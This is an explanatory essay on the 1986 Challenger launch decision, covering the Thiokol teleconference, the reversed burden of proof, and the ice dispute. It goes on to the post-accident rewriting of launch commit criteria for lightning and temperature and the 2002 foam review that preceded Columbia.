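More than 30 people at three sites joined the second call at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol had faxed them charts, some handwritten. Roger Boisjoly explained that cold makes the rubber harder and the grease thicker, so the primary O-ring would take longer to move into the gap and seal it. He compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Bench tests had shown that the secondary ring could keep contact with the metal for about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, as the joint opened, it was much less likely to seal. If the cold slowed the primary ring enough, gas might get past it after the secondary ring could no longer be relied on as a backup.

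Boisjoly's physical evidence came from 51-C, the coldest flight so far. When workers took its boosters apart, they found jet-black grease between the rings, along 80 degrees of the joint's circumference in one booster and 110 degrees in the other. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on 61-A, which launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

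Lund then presented Thiokol's conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their calculated temperature on 51-C. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, for his recommendation. Kilminster said that he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. At that point in the evening, Thiokol's objection was therefore enough to stop the launch.

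Mulloy disputed the engineering, saying that NASA had been flying on the basis that the joint had one dependable seal and that nothing in Thiokol's data changed that. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. According to both Mulloy and Hardy, McDonald then asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the primary. Hardy took this as support for launching, although McDonald spent the break arguing for a delay.

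The caucus was meant to last five minutes but took thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in Utah, opened it by saying that a management decision was necessary. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they were not getting through. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) then decided the matter among themselves, and Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

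They agreed on two reasons to launch. The first was that a primary ring could lose about three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal. That ratio excluded the deeper erosion on STS-2. More importantly, the engineers worried mainly about how late the ring would seal, and cutting pieces out of a ring in a laboratory does not test that. The second reason was that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. But the secondary ring would be just as cold, and NASA had formally stopped counting on it three years earlier.

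At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He said that temperature effects were a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly, who was in the room in Utah, testified that no one had polled him and that he accepted management's right to decide after hearing an engineer out. Lucas later said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight, and Hardy gave similar testimony. Reinartz's question was unlikely to reveal the engineers' opposition, because an engineer could voice it only by contradicting his own company's vice president in front of its customer.

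### Who was not told

McDonald kept arguing after the call ended. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel the launch for three reasons: the O-rings, the ice on the pad, and high seas that were driving the booster recovery ships towards shore. They replied that these were not his concern and that they would pass them on in an advisory capacity.

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. Mulloy told him that the recovery ships would be about 40 miles from where the boosters came down and that NASA would probably lose the boosters' parachutes. Aldrich decided to go ahead. They also talked briefly about the ice, but neither Mulloy nor Reinartz mentioned the argument over the O-rings that had ended 15 minutes earlier.

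Mulloy defended not telling Aldrich about the O-ring concerns by saying that they were a Level III issue that had been resolved at that level, that no launch commit criterion had been violated, and that no waiver was needed. Aldrich did hear about a threat to the parachutes, because the weather in the recovery area exceeded an advisory criterion that required a discussion. Program rules also required critical problems to be reported to Level II and Level I, whether or not a written limit covered them, but relied on project managers to judge which problems were critical.

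Lucas learned the outcome at about 5 a.m., when Reinartz and Mulloy told him that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern but everyone now agreed there was no problem, and showed him Kilminster's signed fax. He knew by then that Thiokol's first position had included the 53°F limit. Lucas spoke to Aldrich and to Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator, before the launch but did not mention it to either, because Reinartz, not Lucas, reported to Aldrich. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

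### Three temperature limits and a missing one

Part of the disagreement was about which temperature a limit applied to. Three figures came up, and they measured different things.

| Figure | What it measured | Its status on 27 January | Challenger's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31°F | Air temperature (allowed range 31–99°F) | Launch commit criterion | 26°F forecast for 9:38, 36°F at liftoff |
| 40°F | Mean temperature of the propellant (allowed range 40–90°F) | Requirement for the motor | About 55°F |
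| 53°F | Calculated O-ring temperature on 51-C | Minimum proposed by Thiokol | About 28–30°F, estimated afterwards |

The launch commit criteria had no temperature limit for the joint, and nobody measured its temperature directly. The figures in the Rogers Commission's report come from a thermal model of the booster's surface near the joint, on the assumption that the ring inside was equally cold. This probably explains some of the confusion in early accounts. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Launch Was Warned About Cold* gave Thiokol's proposed limit as 51°F, which was the air temperature at the 51-C launch.

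Launching on time at the forecast 26°F would have violated the air temperature limit. Challenger met the limit because a two-hour delay gave the air time to warm after sunrise.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch, after NASA had flown successfully with the existing criteria 24 times. With a 53°F limit, he said, the shuttle might not be able to launch until April. His procedural point was reasonable, because limits set calmly in advance are less useful if people can change them the night before a launch. But dropping a limit at the last minute should be harder than adding one, because adding one risks an unnecessary delay, while dropping one risks losing the vehicle.

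His other two points were weaker. All 24 earlier flights had joints at 53°F or warmer, so the proposed limit would not have stopped any of them, and their success was not evidence that the shuttle was safe without it. Some of those flights launched in January and February, so a wait until April was unlikely. Two days earlier, forecasters had expected temperatures in the sixties. Waiting until the afternoon, as Thiokol first suggested, would not have been enough, because the highest air temperature recorded near the launch site on the 28th was 43°F. But the delay would probably have lasted days, not months.

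While his colleagues were off the line, McDonald asked how NASA could accept a recommendation to launch below 40°F when, as he understood it, the motor was qualified from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the range applied to the mean temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine". He said the propellant was so massive and insulated so well that several hours at 100 below zero would change its mean temperature by only a few degrees.

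The wording seems to support Mulloy. According to the Rogers Commission, a committee certifying the shuttle had asked NASA in 1980 to fire motors across that range, and it too specified the mean temperature of the propellant. But Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, said during the teleconference that he thought the motor was qualified from 40 to 90°F, so he had read the limit the way McDonald did. Whichever reading was right, a limit on the propellant's mean temperature, which barely changes during one freezing night, could not protect a rubber seal near the outside of the booster.

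McDonald also argued that launch commit criteria should follow from the narrowest range to which any part was qualified, so that flying outside that range already violated them. This was wrong about the criteria in force, since NASA allowed launches in air at 31°F. But it was a good rule for what the criteria should have been, and it required evidence more directly than the 53°F limit did. Thiokol had chosen 53°F because it was the lowest temperature at which the boosters had flown, yet the flight at that temperature, 51-C, had the worst soot of any. Mulloy could fairly ask why 53°F should be the dividing line. McDonald said he could see why NASA took issue with 53°F, but not why it would accept anything under 40°F.

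There was little test evidence below 40°F. Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which a full-size ring had sealed, but those used a test device, not a real joint. The coldest test he knew of that included both the rings and the putty was a motor firing at 40°F, and workers had smoothed the putty by hand beforehand. The complete joint would therefore be colder at launch than in any test of it that Mulloy could name, whether or not 53°F was the right limit.

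### The burden of proof reversed

One of Boisjoly's colleagues described the evening as a meeting where the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Boisjoly testified that this was the exact opposite of a normal readiness review. Lund, whose change of position made Thiokol's reversal possible, told the commissioners that the company had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he did not realize this until several days later.

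Kilminster's recommendation shows the switch in the burden of proof most clearly. When he came back on the line, he called the data inconclusive and recommended a launch. Under the usual burden of proof, inconclusive data on a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle would have been a reason not to launch.

Richard Feynman pointed out in the hearings that the engineers could not have met the standard they faced, which was to prove that the motor would not work. Boisjoly claimed only that the cold made a failure more likely, and no argument could turn that into proof. The two boosters had six field joints between them, and five of the six held on 28 January, so a claim that cold joints always fail would have been false.

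Some participants rejected this account. Hardy testified that the discussion was no more heated than many others about flight readiness and that nobody had been kept from speaking. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him and had probably affected the engineers more than the managers. All three may have been sincere. Mulloy was entitled to question a recommendation that departed from Thiokol's earlier advice and rested partly on one flight, but the lack of good answers to his questions should not have counted in favour of launching.

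### The ice

A second dispute about the cold, over ice on the launch pad, did reach Aldrich and Moore. Workers didn't have time before the launch to drain all the water pipes on the pad, so they left some trickling to keep them from freezing. Wind spread the water over the launch tower, where it froze into sheets and into icicles up to two feet long. An inspection team arrived at 1:30 a.m. and found ice up to three inches thick. Ice also covered the way to the astronauts' emergency escape baskets, and the Rogers Commission thought that someone should have told the crew.

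Rockwell International, which had built the orbiter, feared that flying ice would damage the orbiter's heat-shielding tiles. Its engineers could not predict how ice would ricochet or what would happen to the ice on the launch platform. They were also unsure whether "aspiration", the inrush of air when the boosters ignite, would drag ice towards the shuttle. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division from California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not think it was safe to launch.

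Rockwell's message had softened by the time it reached the mission management team's 9 a.m. meeting. Robert Glaysher, one of the two Rockwell managers there, testified that he had said Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered that Glaysher would not give an unqualified go, because the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify, but did not insist on a delay. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, said it had not sounded like one of Rockwell's normal no-go calls. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, never used the words "no-go". He had told NASA by phone that serious damage was probably unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen.

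NASA's engineers had calculated that ice falling from the tower would land well short of the shuttle even in a stronger wind. Charles Stevenson, who led the ice team, testified to the Rogers Commission that this calculation left out aspiration, which could draw the ice toward the shuttle. His team agreed to the launch once "the opinion had developed" that this would not happen. Photographs later showed that falling ice had not caused the tile damage Rockwell feared. That outcome does little to justify the decision, since nobody at the meeting could have known it.

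Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Petrone that in his experience of launch conferences, "maybe" was not an answer. Rockwell's managers could have said no-go, but they didn't, nor did they call Aldrich after the meeting to press the point. Aldrich could have asked them to choose between go and no-go. Under the usual burden of proof, he would not have needed to ask, because a contractor that cannot assure that its vehicle is safe has not certified it.

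The ice team also took temperature readings that might have reopened the previous night's argument. While inspecting the pad between 7 and 9 a.m., B. K. Davis used an infrared thermometer to measure the boosters and got about 25°F on the left one and 8°F near the bottom of the right one, which contained the joint that failed. The team later corrected the second figure to 19°F because of an instrument error, and Davis estimated that the area had warmed to between 28 and 30°F by launch. Davis and Stevenson did not report the readings at the time because, Stevenson explained, there was no requirement for the temperature of the boosters.

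The nose cone of the external fuel tank fell to 10°F that morning. Because of a written temperature limit, officials had to grant a waiver during the countdown, according to an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report. The limit did not prevent the launch, but it required someone with authority to look at the temperature first.

Davis also recommended launching as early as possible, because sunlight would loosen the ice, and Moore agreed. Thiokol's engineers had wanted to launch later in the day so that the joints could warm up, but the people choosing the launch time knew only about the ice.

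### What the flight record supported

Mulloy's 24 successful flights were weaker evidence than they sound. If every flight had the same chance *r* of a loss, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be (1 − *r*)^24. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

If the loss rate were about 12% per flight, 24 flights in a row would still be safe about one time in 20, so the record of 24 safe flights cannot rule out that rate at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the flights were alike, but their joint temperatures differed. Only four flights had joints at 63°F or colder, and the same calculation for those four alone gives an upper limit of 53% on the loss rate. No flight had joints colder than 53°F, so the record sets no upper limit for those temperatures.

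NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier shuttle flights. On seven of those flights, a field joint had erosion, soot past an O-ring or other signs of heat.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with signs of heat in a field joint |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. This somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. Higher pressure in the leak test had also increased the damage, and all four cold flights came after that change. Among the 15 flights since the change, the chance is still only about 1 in 90. Without 61-C, which had landed nine days before the teleconference, it is about 1 in 36.

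The people on the teleconference mostly compared flights that had suffered O-ring damage. Among those flights, damage seems unrelated to temperature, because it occurred on 51-C at 53°F and on 61-A at 75°F. Including the flights without damage reveals a link to cold, because all of them had launched at 66°F or above.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used all 23 flights to estimate the risk. They fitted a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of damage as a straight line in temperature. With *p* as the probability that a given primary ring shows damage and *t* as the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted line was

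log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 *t*.

At 60°F this gives each ring about a 14% chance of damage, or fewer than one damaged ring among the six on average. At 31°F, roughly the temperature of Challenger's joints, the chance rises to about 82%, or an average of about five damaged rings.

A damaged ring destroys a shuttle only if gas also gets past the primary ring and then the secondary. After allowing for these steps, Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. If we treat these figures as exact and apply the rule for a delay that only reduces a danger, NASA should have launched that morning only if waiting for warmer weather would have done more than 11% as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. A few days' delay cannot have done nearly that much harm. The 2% figure is also alarming,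 because a launch on a warm day would still have carried a risk of about 1 in 50.

The 13% is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The model extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and the probabilities for the later steps are based on a handful of cases. The cold may also have introduced dangers, such as ice in the joints, that no earlier flight could have revealed because every earlier joint had been at 53°F or above. According to the Rogers Commission's appendix on launch preparations, about seven inches of rain had fallen since Challenger reached the pad, and workers had once found water in the booster joints of an earlier mission, STS-9, though nobody had documented it. Tests after the accident showed that water in a joint could freeze and push the secondary ring out of its sealing position.

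Thiokol also had evidence from tests on the ground. In August 1985 Brian Russell had written to Marshall about tests in which engineers compressed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. The tests were harsher than a real ignition, in which gas pressure also pushes the ring into place, and joints at 75°F had sealed in flight. The tests could not show the temperature at which a joint would fail, but they supported Boisjoly's explanation of why the cold mattered, which made it harder to dismiss 51-C as a coincidence.

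Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. None of the charts they faxed plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and the charts left out the undamaged flights. Tufte drew such a plot, with a score for the severity of the damage, and it makes the danger of launching below 30°F look obvious.

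Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that Tufte's plot was itself flawed. It combined erosion with soot, although the engineers' argument that night was about gas getting past the O-ring. It also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and used temperatures the engineers did not have. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but these points seem right, and they make it unfair to blame the engineers for failing to draw Tufte's chart in an afternoon.

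Tufte's basic point still holds, since a table of all the flights would have answered the objection about 61-A. The engineers had a few hours and only some of the numbers. Mulloy, Hardy and Mason were in a much better position than the engineers to ask for the rest, and could have held the launch until someone had collected them.

### The commission's findings

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed. One of its four findings about the decision was that a well-managed system would have flagged the growing doubts about the joint. Thomas, the launch director, said he would have expected a 53°F limit in the launch commit criteria and would not have launched below it. He said this after the accident, as did everyone else who told the commissioners they would have stopped the flight. But his claim is plausible, because he would only have had to follow a written limit, not take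 the engineers' side in a technical argument.

The commission also found that Marshall's managers tended to try to solve serious problems internally when they should have passed them on. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". That motive is an inference, and Mason disputed it in his testimony. But it fits Lund's account of the evening, and the managers had no new test or measurement that would explain the reversal.

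The commission agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell's position on the ice had been ambiguous, and it did not find that NASA had overruled a no-go. It still considered it inadvisable to launch in those conditions, and it criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

The remaining finding was that the waivers of the boosters' launch constraint had compromised flight safety, and that no system required every level of management to consider them.

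## How launch criteria were rewritten after 1986

The launch commit criteria for Challenger set no temperature limit for the booster joints, so the engineers who wanted one had to argue for it the night before launch. NASA later set stricter temperature limits for the shuttle. But the best-documented criteria are those for lightning, which NASA and the US Air Force rewrote after an uncrewed rocket was lost in March 1987 and have revised many times since.

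### Apollo 12 and Atlas-Centaur 67

Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice as it climbed from Florida in November 1969. The spacecraft's telemetry came back after a young NASA engineer suggested a fix, according to FOX Weather's *How lightning striking Apollo 12 forever changed NASA's launch weather policies*. The strikes might also have damaged the parachute release mechanism, according to AccuWeather's *How the weather almost spelled disaster for Apollo 12*, but the crew reached the Moon and returned safely to Earth ten days after launch.

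At the time, the only lightning rule was to avoid flying through thunderstorm clouds. *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, by Roeder and McNamara, who worked for the Air Force squadron that forecasts the weather for Cape Canaveral launches, explains why this was not enough. A rocket and its hot exhaust conduct electricity, so they can concentrate the electric field around them more than a hundredfold. They can therefore trigger lightning in a field about a hundredth as strong as natural lightning requires, and some clouds that never produce lightning have fields that strong. NASA wrote new rules within months to cover such conditions.

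A possible lightning strike on an Atlas rocket in 1976 led to no changes. It disturbed the telemetry for about 30 seconds, but the mission succeeded, and apparently nobody looked closely into whether the rocket had triggered the lightning.

On 26 March 1987 Atlas-Centaur 67 took off in heavy rain carrying a military communications satellite. About 48 seconds into the flight, it triggered a lightning flash to the ground. *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* (Christian, Mazur and colleagues, 1989), which drew on the investigation board's studies, traced the loss to a stray signal that the lightning sent into the guidance computer's wiring. The computer swung the engines to one side, and the rocket broke apart. The rocket cost $78 million and the satellite $83 million.

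Electric field sensors near the pad had given ample warning. UPI (1987) reported a strength of 7,360 volts per metre at liftoff and 8,207 two minutes earlier. A reading of 1,000 would have been enough to delay a shuttle, but the Atlas-Centaur rules had no such limit. A NASA spokesman said their only electrical constraint was a ban on launching with lightning within five miles of the pad. *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that sixteen minutes before launch, instruments had recorded a strike 17.8 miles away, but none within five miles. Before his full board had met, Jon Busse, who led the investigation, said that from what he knew the launch team had not violated its restrictions.

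*Weather and launch failures*, a retrospective essay in The Space Review, argues instead that the rules were adequate and the team ignored them. It lists another rule, against flying through cloud more than 5,000 feet thick if any part of it was at freezing temperature. Bad weather had grounded the reconnaissance aircraft and driven off the helicopters watching for lightning, and reports from passing aircraft conflicted. Eventually the Air Force meteorologist said, "Okay, I'm go if you are." His job was only to say whether the weather met the rules, and the essay takes his answer to mean he did not know.

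Both accounts may be partly right, since the team could have met the lightning rule without confirming that it met the cloud rule. The essay should be read with some caution, because it also claims that the shuttle had no temperature limit when Challenger flew, when there was an air temperature limit of 31°F. But if its account of the countdown is right, the unclear wording of the rules was a smaller problem than the lack of clear evidence about the weather. The team could not tell whether the weather met the rules and launched anyway, much as Thiokol's managers had recommended launching on data they called inconclusive.

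The National Research Council's *Meteorological Support for Space Operations* (1988) pointed out that NASA and the Air Force's weather service had been operating the world's largest network of electric field sensors, but that the launch criteria did not use its measurements to guard against triggered lightning. The council recommended that NASA work out how the danger to a rocket rises with each weather variable and base its rules on those figures. It considered this urgent because NASA expected to launch more often and would be less willing to accept delays.

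After the accident, many groups proposed new lightning rules, some of which conflicted, so NASA and the Air Force squadron set up a committee of scientists to advise on them. The committee, now called the Lightning Advisory Panel, led to a major revision of the rules in 1988.

### Who has to prove what

NASA-STD-4010A, the lightning standard approved in September 2023 (NASA, 2023), contains 35 requirements. Most deal with particular kinds of cloud or measurement, but the general provisions, which come first, mainly assign the burden of proof.

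A launch operator must have "clear and convincing evidence" that the launch would not break any of the rules, so agreeing to launch because others agree is not enough. Roeder and McNamara describe how the Air Force squadron applied the same standard of evidence in about 2006. Every member of a weather team of up to eight people had to agree that the conditions met the rules, and if any member had any doubt, the team had to treat the rules as violated. The team needed the launch weather director's approval to change a rule's status from violated to met.

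When it is unclear which of several rules applies, the operator must follow every rule that might. Some narrower provisions work the same way. If clouds of different types touch, the operator usually has to apply the strictest evaluation to the whole mass, though the standard lists several exceptions. If one method detects rain, the operator can't use another method to rule it out. An official who wants to launch therefore gains little by arguing that the wording is unclear, and needs convincing evidence to argue that it is clearly in their favour.

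Some rules allow an earlier launch if radar or field sensors give low readings. An operator who relies on such readings must use all the applicable readings, and may not switch off an available instrument "to create the appearance of meeting a requirement". According to The Space Review, launch teams in the 1980s tended to collect weather data until they got an answer they liked and then stop.

An invented example shows how much harm this habit can do. Suppose the weather is dangerous, but each reading has a 20% chance of wrongly showing that it is safe. A team that takes up to five independent readings and stops at the first good one will get a "go" with probability

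1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

If all five readings must be good, the probability falls to about 0.03%. But the stricter policy blocks more launches in safe weather. If each reading then has a 20% chance of wrongly showing danger, the team will get five good readings only about 33% of the time. Real readings are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the trade-off remains.

The essay also gives an example of the opposite policy. Before an Atlas launch from California in November 1985, a balloon had measured acceptable winds, but the meteorologist expected them to change and recommended one more balloon. Colleagues protested that they already had enough data. The test director sent up the second balloon anyway, and 15 minutes before the planned liftoff the results showed that the winds exceeded the rocket's limit by 18%.

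Anyone who proposes an alternative rule must show clearly and convincingly that it is at least as safe as the one it replaces. By contrast, weather officers do not have to prove a danger before they report it. Under the older "good sense" rule, they were to report any hazard the other rules did not cover, and the official in charge of the launch decision could then hold the countdown. The 2023 standard drops the name but still requires the official with final approval to determine whether an unlisted lightning hazard exists and, if it does, not to launch.

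The new wording leaves the official less discretion than the old "may hold", but it covers only lightning, whereas the old rule covered any hazardous condition. It is also not one of the 35 numbered requirements, and it uses "will", which the standard defines as an expected outcome, instead of "shall", which marks a requirement. This may be unavoidable, because nobody can write a precise, verifiable rule about an unforeseen danger.

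Under the standard, some gaps in the evidence do not count against a launch. If observers can see the base of a cloud layer but not its top, and radar detects almost nothing, the operator treats the layer as having no thickness. NASA programs can adapt the requirements if a technical authority formally approves. NASA does not list the standard among those mandatory across the agency, but Space Force and civil aviation regulations refer to it, so it also covers many launches that NASA does not run.

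Operators and safety staff also wanted to know the reasons for the rules. In 2010, *Rationales for the Lightning Flight-Commit Criteria*, by Willett, Merceret and colleagues, gave the scientific and operational justification for each one. A similar document might have helped settle the argument over the motor's 40°F limit the night before Challenger flew.

### An anvil cloud four miles away

An anvil cloud is the flat sheet that spreads from the top of a thunderstorm or another tall cloud. It can carry charge far from the storm and may later break off. The table gives the 2023 rules for an anvil that is partly at or above freezing temperature near the flight path. Unless stated otherwise, each wait starts at the last lightning in the anvil or the cloud that produced it.

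| Distance from the flight path (nautical miles) | Anvil still attached | Anvil detached |
|---|---|---|
| Path goes through the anvil | No launch | Wait 4 hours after any lightning in the detached anvil, and 3 hours after it detached |
| Up to 3 | No launch | Wait 30 minutes, then 2.5 hours more unless field sensors and radar give low readings |
| 3 to 5 | Wait 3 hours | Wait 30 minutes |
| 5 to 10 | Wait 30 minutes | Wait 30 minutes |

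Suppose a rocket's path would pass four nautical miles from such an anvil, and the last lightning was at 2:00 p.m. If the anvil is still attached, the earliest launch time is 5:00. If it broke off at 2:10 and there has been no lightning since, the rocket can launch at 2:30. If the weather team can't tell whether the anvil has broken off, both rules might apply, so the team has to follow both and wait until 5:00. The ambiguity rule can delay the launch by two and a half hours, which is longer than the Artemis II launch window.

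The temperature matters because charge builds up mainly where ice and liquid water mix. If an attached anvil were entirely below freezing within five nautical miles of the path, the anvil rule would not require a wait when the path was four miles from the anvil. To avoid a wait at the same distance from a detached anvil, the anvil would have to be below freezing everywhere within ten nautical miles of the path. For a path through an attached anvil or within three miles of it, the operator would also need weak radar echoes near the path. Other rules would still apply, including the usual 30-minute wait after lightning within ten nautical miles.

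The example also shows that precise rules still require judgment. They specify distances, and times to the minute, but someone has to decide whether two clouds are touching.

### Changing the rules between launches

The scientists who revise these rules can measure electric fields without putting a rocket at risk. Roeder and McNamara describe an example from the summer of 1996. Just after sunrise, the ground sensors sometimes recorded fields above the limit of 1,000 volts per metre with no significant clouds nearby. Usually only one sensor was affected, which suggested that the field was too shallow to endanger a rocket, but nobody had confirmed this. Early that summer the effect put a shuttle launch at risk of being scrubbed, but it faded in time for the shuttle to lift off on schedule.

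NASA sent up balloons with field sensors later that summer and found that the effect was shallow and harmless, as engineers had suspected. It waited for this result before allowing launches with readings between 1,000 and 1,500 volts per metre caused by the effect. A later version of the rule dropped the need to identify the cause, provided that any clouds nearby were transparent or too low and warm to hold much charge.

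In a larger study that followed, a research aircraft measured electric fields inside clouds during three periods in 2000 and 2001. Its organisers chose anvil clouds and thick cloud layers because the rules for these caused the most violations and questions from launch customers, and could probably be relaxed the most.

The research flights first made the lightning rules tighter rather than looser. Many of the rules depend on the distance to the edge of a cloud. When weather officers could not see the edge, they placed it where the radar echo fell to 10 dBZ, which on this logarithmic scale is ten times as strong as 0 dBZ. The aircraft measured electric fields strong enough to trigger lightning where the echo was close to 5 dBZ, outside what the rules counted as the cloud. The Air Force and NASA responded immediately, in 2003, by moving the radar edge to 0 dBZ, which left a margin below the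 weakest echo where the aircraft had measured dangerous fields.

The same measurements then justified relaxing the anvil rule in 2005. Within five nautical miles of an attached anvil, the required wait after lightning was cut from three hours to 30 minutes if the nearby cloud was below freezing and a new measure of its radar echo was low enough. Roeder and McNamara estimated that this would increase launch opportunities by 30% on average when anvils were present, and save about $75,000 a year. The launch sites' radars could not yet calculate the new measure, so the team used a partial workaround at first. By 2023 NASA was using a different measure, the strongest echo in the part of the cloud above the freezing level.

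The case for relaxing the anvil rule was based on measurements of the hazard itself, from a study that could also show that a rule was too loose. The argument for accepting O-ring damage had instead relied on earlier rockets having survived.

### What the caution costs

According to a 1995 study cited by Roeder and McNamara, the lightning rules had scrubbed nearly 5% of launches from Cape Canaveral and delayed 35%. Before the rules changed substantially in 1998, the scrub rate was 4.7% at Cape Canaveral and 5.4% at Vandenberg in California, which has very few thunderstorms. Vandenberg's similar rate fits the explanation that most of the rules guard against lightning that the rocket itself would trigger.

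A scrub cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million, depending on the rocket. Florida had about 30 launches a year when Roeder and McNamara wrote. If 5% of them were scrubbed, the scrubs would cost between about $225,000 and $1.5 million a year. Even at the higher figure, preventing one loss like Atlas-Centaur 67 every 107 years would cover the cost. This estimate leaves out inflation, the delays, the cost of the sensors and the weather team, the strain of repeated launch attempts on the people involved, and the possibility that the lost rocket has a crew.

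Weighing delay against loss gives a similar answer for a single launch. If a scrub costs $1 million and losing the rocket costs $161 million, it is better to scrub whenever the chance of loss is above about 0.6%. No weather officer can estimate that chance to a fraction of a percent during a countdown, so it makes sense to do the calculation beforehand and give them distances and waiting times to follow.

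NASA reported in 2023 that no rocket launched in the United States had triggered or intercepted lightning since Atlas-Centaur 67 and the rigorous use of launch rules that followed it. This record is better evidence for the rules as a whole than for any one of them. Nobody knows how many of the scrubbed launches would have been struck, or whether somewhat looser rules would have worked as well, and field measurements are the best way to find out.

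### The shuttle's temperature limits

Officials waived one temperature limit on the morning of Challenger's last flight. A late edition of NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, for shuttle flights from STS-129 onwards, states that the weather constraints "shall not be waived".

The later criteria set temperature limits for both fuelling and launch. The team could not begin loading propellant if the air had averaged below 41.3°F over the previous 24 hours or had dropped below 33°F at any time. The 33°F limit is the freezing point plus one degree for instrument error. The launch limit depended on wind and humidity, and its lowest value, 36°F, was still five degrees above the limit in force in 1986. If the humidity sensor failed, the team had to use the limits for the driest air, which were the strictest.

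A launch violated the limit if the air stayed too cold for more than 30 minutes. The team could clear the violation by using a written calculation to show that later warming from air and sunlight had outweighed the cooling while the air was below the limit. To be cautious, the calculation used the least sunlight the pad could receive at that hour. The team could then proceed without a waiver, using a method engineers had agreed on before anyone was waiting to launch.

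Challenger would almost certainly have failed this test. The air had been below freezing for hours and had only reached 36°F by liftoff, so there was little warming to offset the cold.

NASA based the fuelling limits on preventing ice, not on the O-rings or any other single part. The 41.3°F average matched the coldest 1% of days at the launch site, which engineers already used when assessing the shuttle's design. With these limits, project teams did not have to calculate the temperatures of their own parts during the countdown before fuelling could begin, though the limits would sometimes have held back a shuttle whose parts were all warm enough.

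## Who could say no at NASA, from Columbia to Artemis

Launch criteria cover only foreseen dangers. For the rest, NASA depends on people who can say no, and in June 1986 the Rogers Commission recommended changing who those people were and what they were told.

The commission found that project managers at the field centres felt more accountable to their own centres than to the shuttle program, so it wanted the program manager to control the money and the work. It asked for a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have no part in running the program. It also wanted a policy on who could impose and remove launch constraints, which Mulloy had done alone. It asked NASA to record readiness reviews and mission management team meetings, and recommended that the flight's commander or a representative attend the readiness review and take part in accepting the vehicle.

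NASA set up the safety office and moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson to headquarters. Ten years later it moved control back to Johnson. By 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the safety staff depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding.

### The foam review of October 2002

On 7 October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank during the launch of STS-112 and dented a metal ring on one of the boosters. The foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over a fitting that joined the tank to the orbiter. NASA had classed the earlier losses it knew of from this ramp as in-flight anomalies, which teams had to resolve before the next flight. This time managers only asked the tank project to look for the cause, and set a deadline after the next launch.

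At the readiness review for that launch, on 31 October, the tank project argued that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk, because the ramp had not changed and no foam loss had ever endangered a flight. Officials accepted this argument. The Columbia board's report (2003) called the rationale flawed. Nobody had explained why the foam came off, or shown that the next piece would be no larger and would hit nothing vital. As with the O-rings, officials treated earlier safe returns as evidence about a failure they did not understand.

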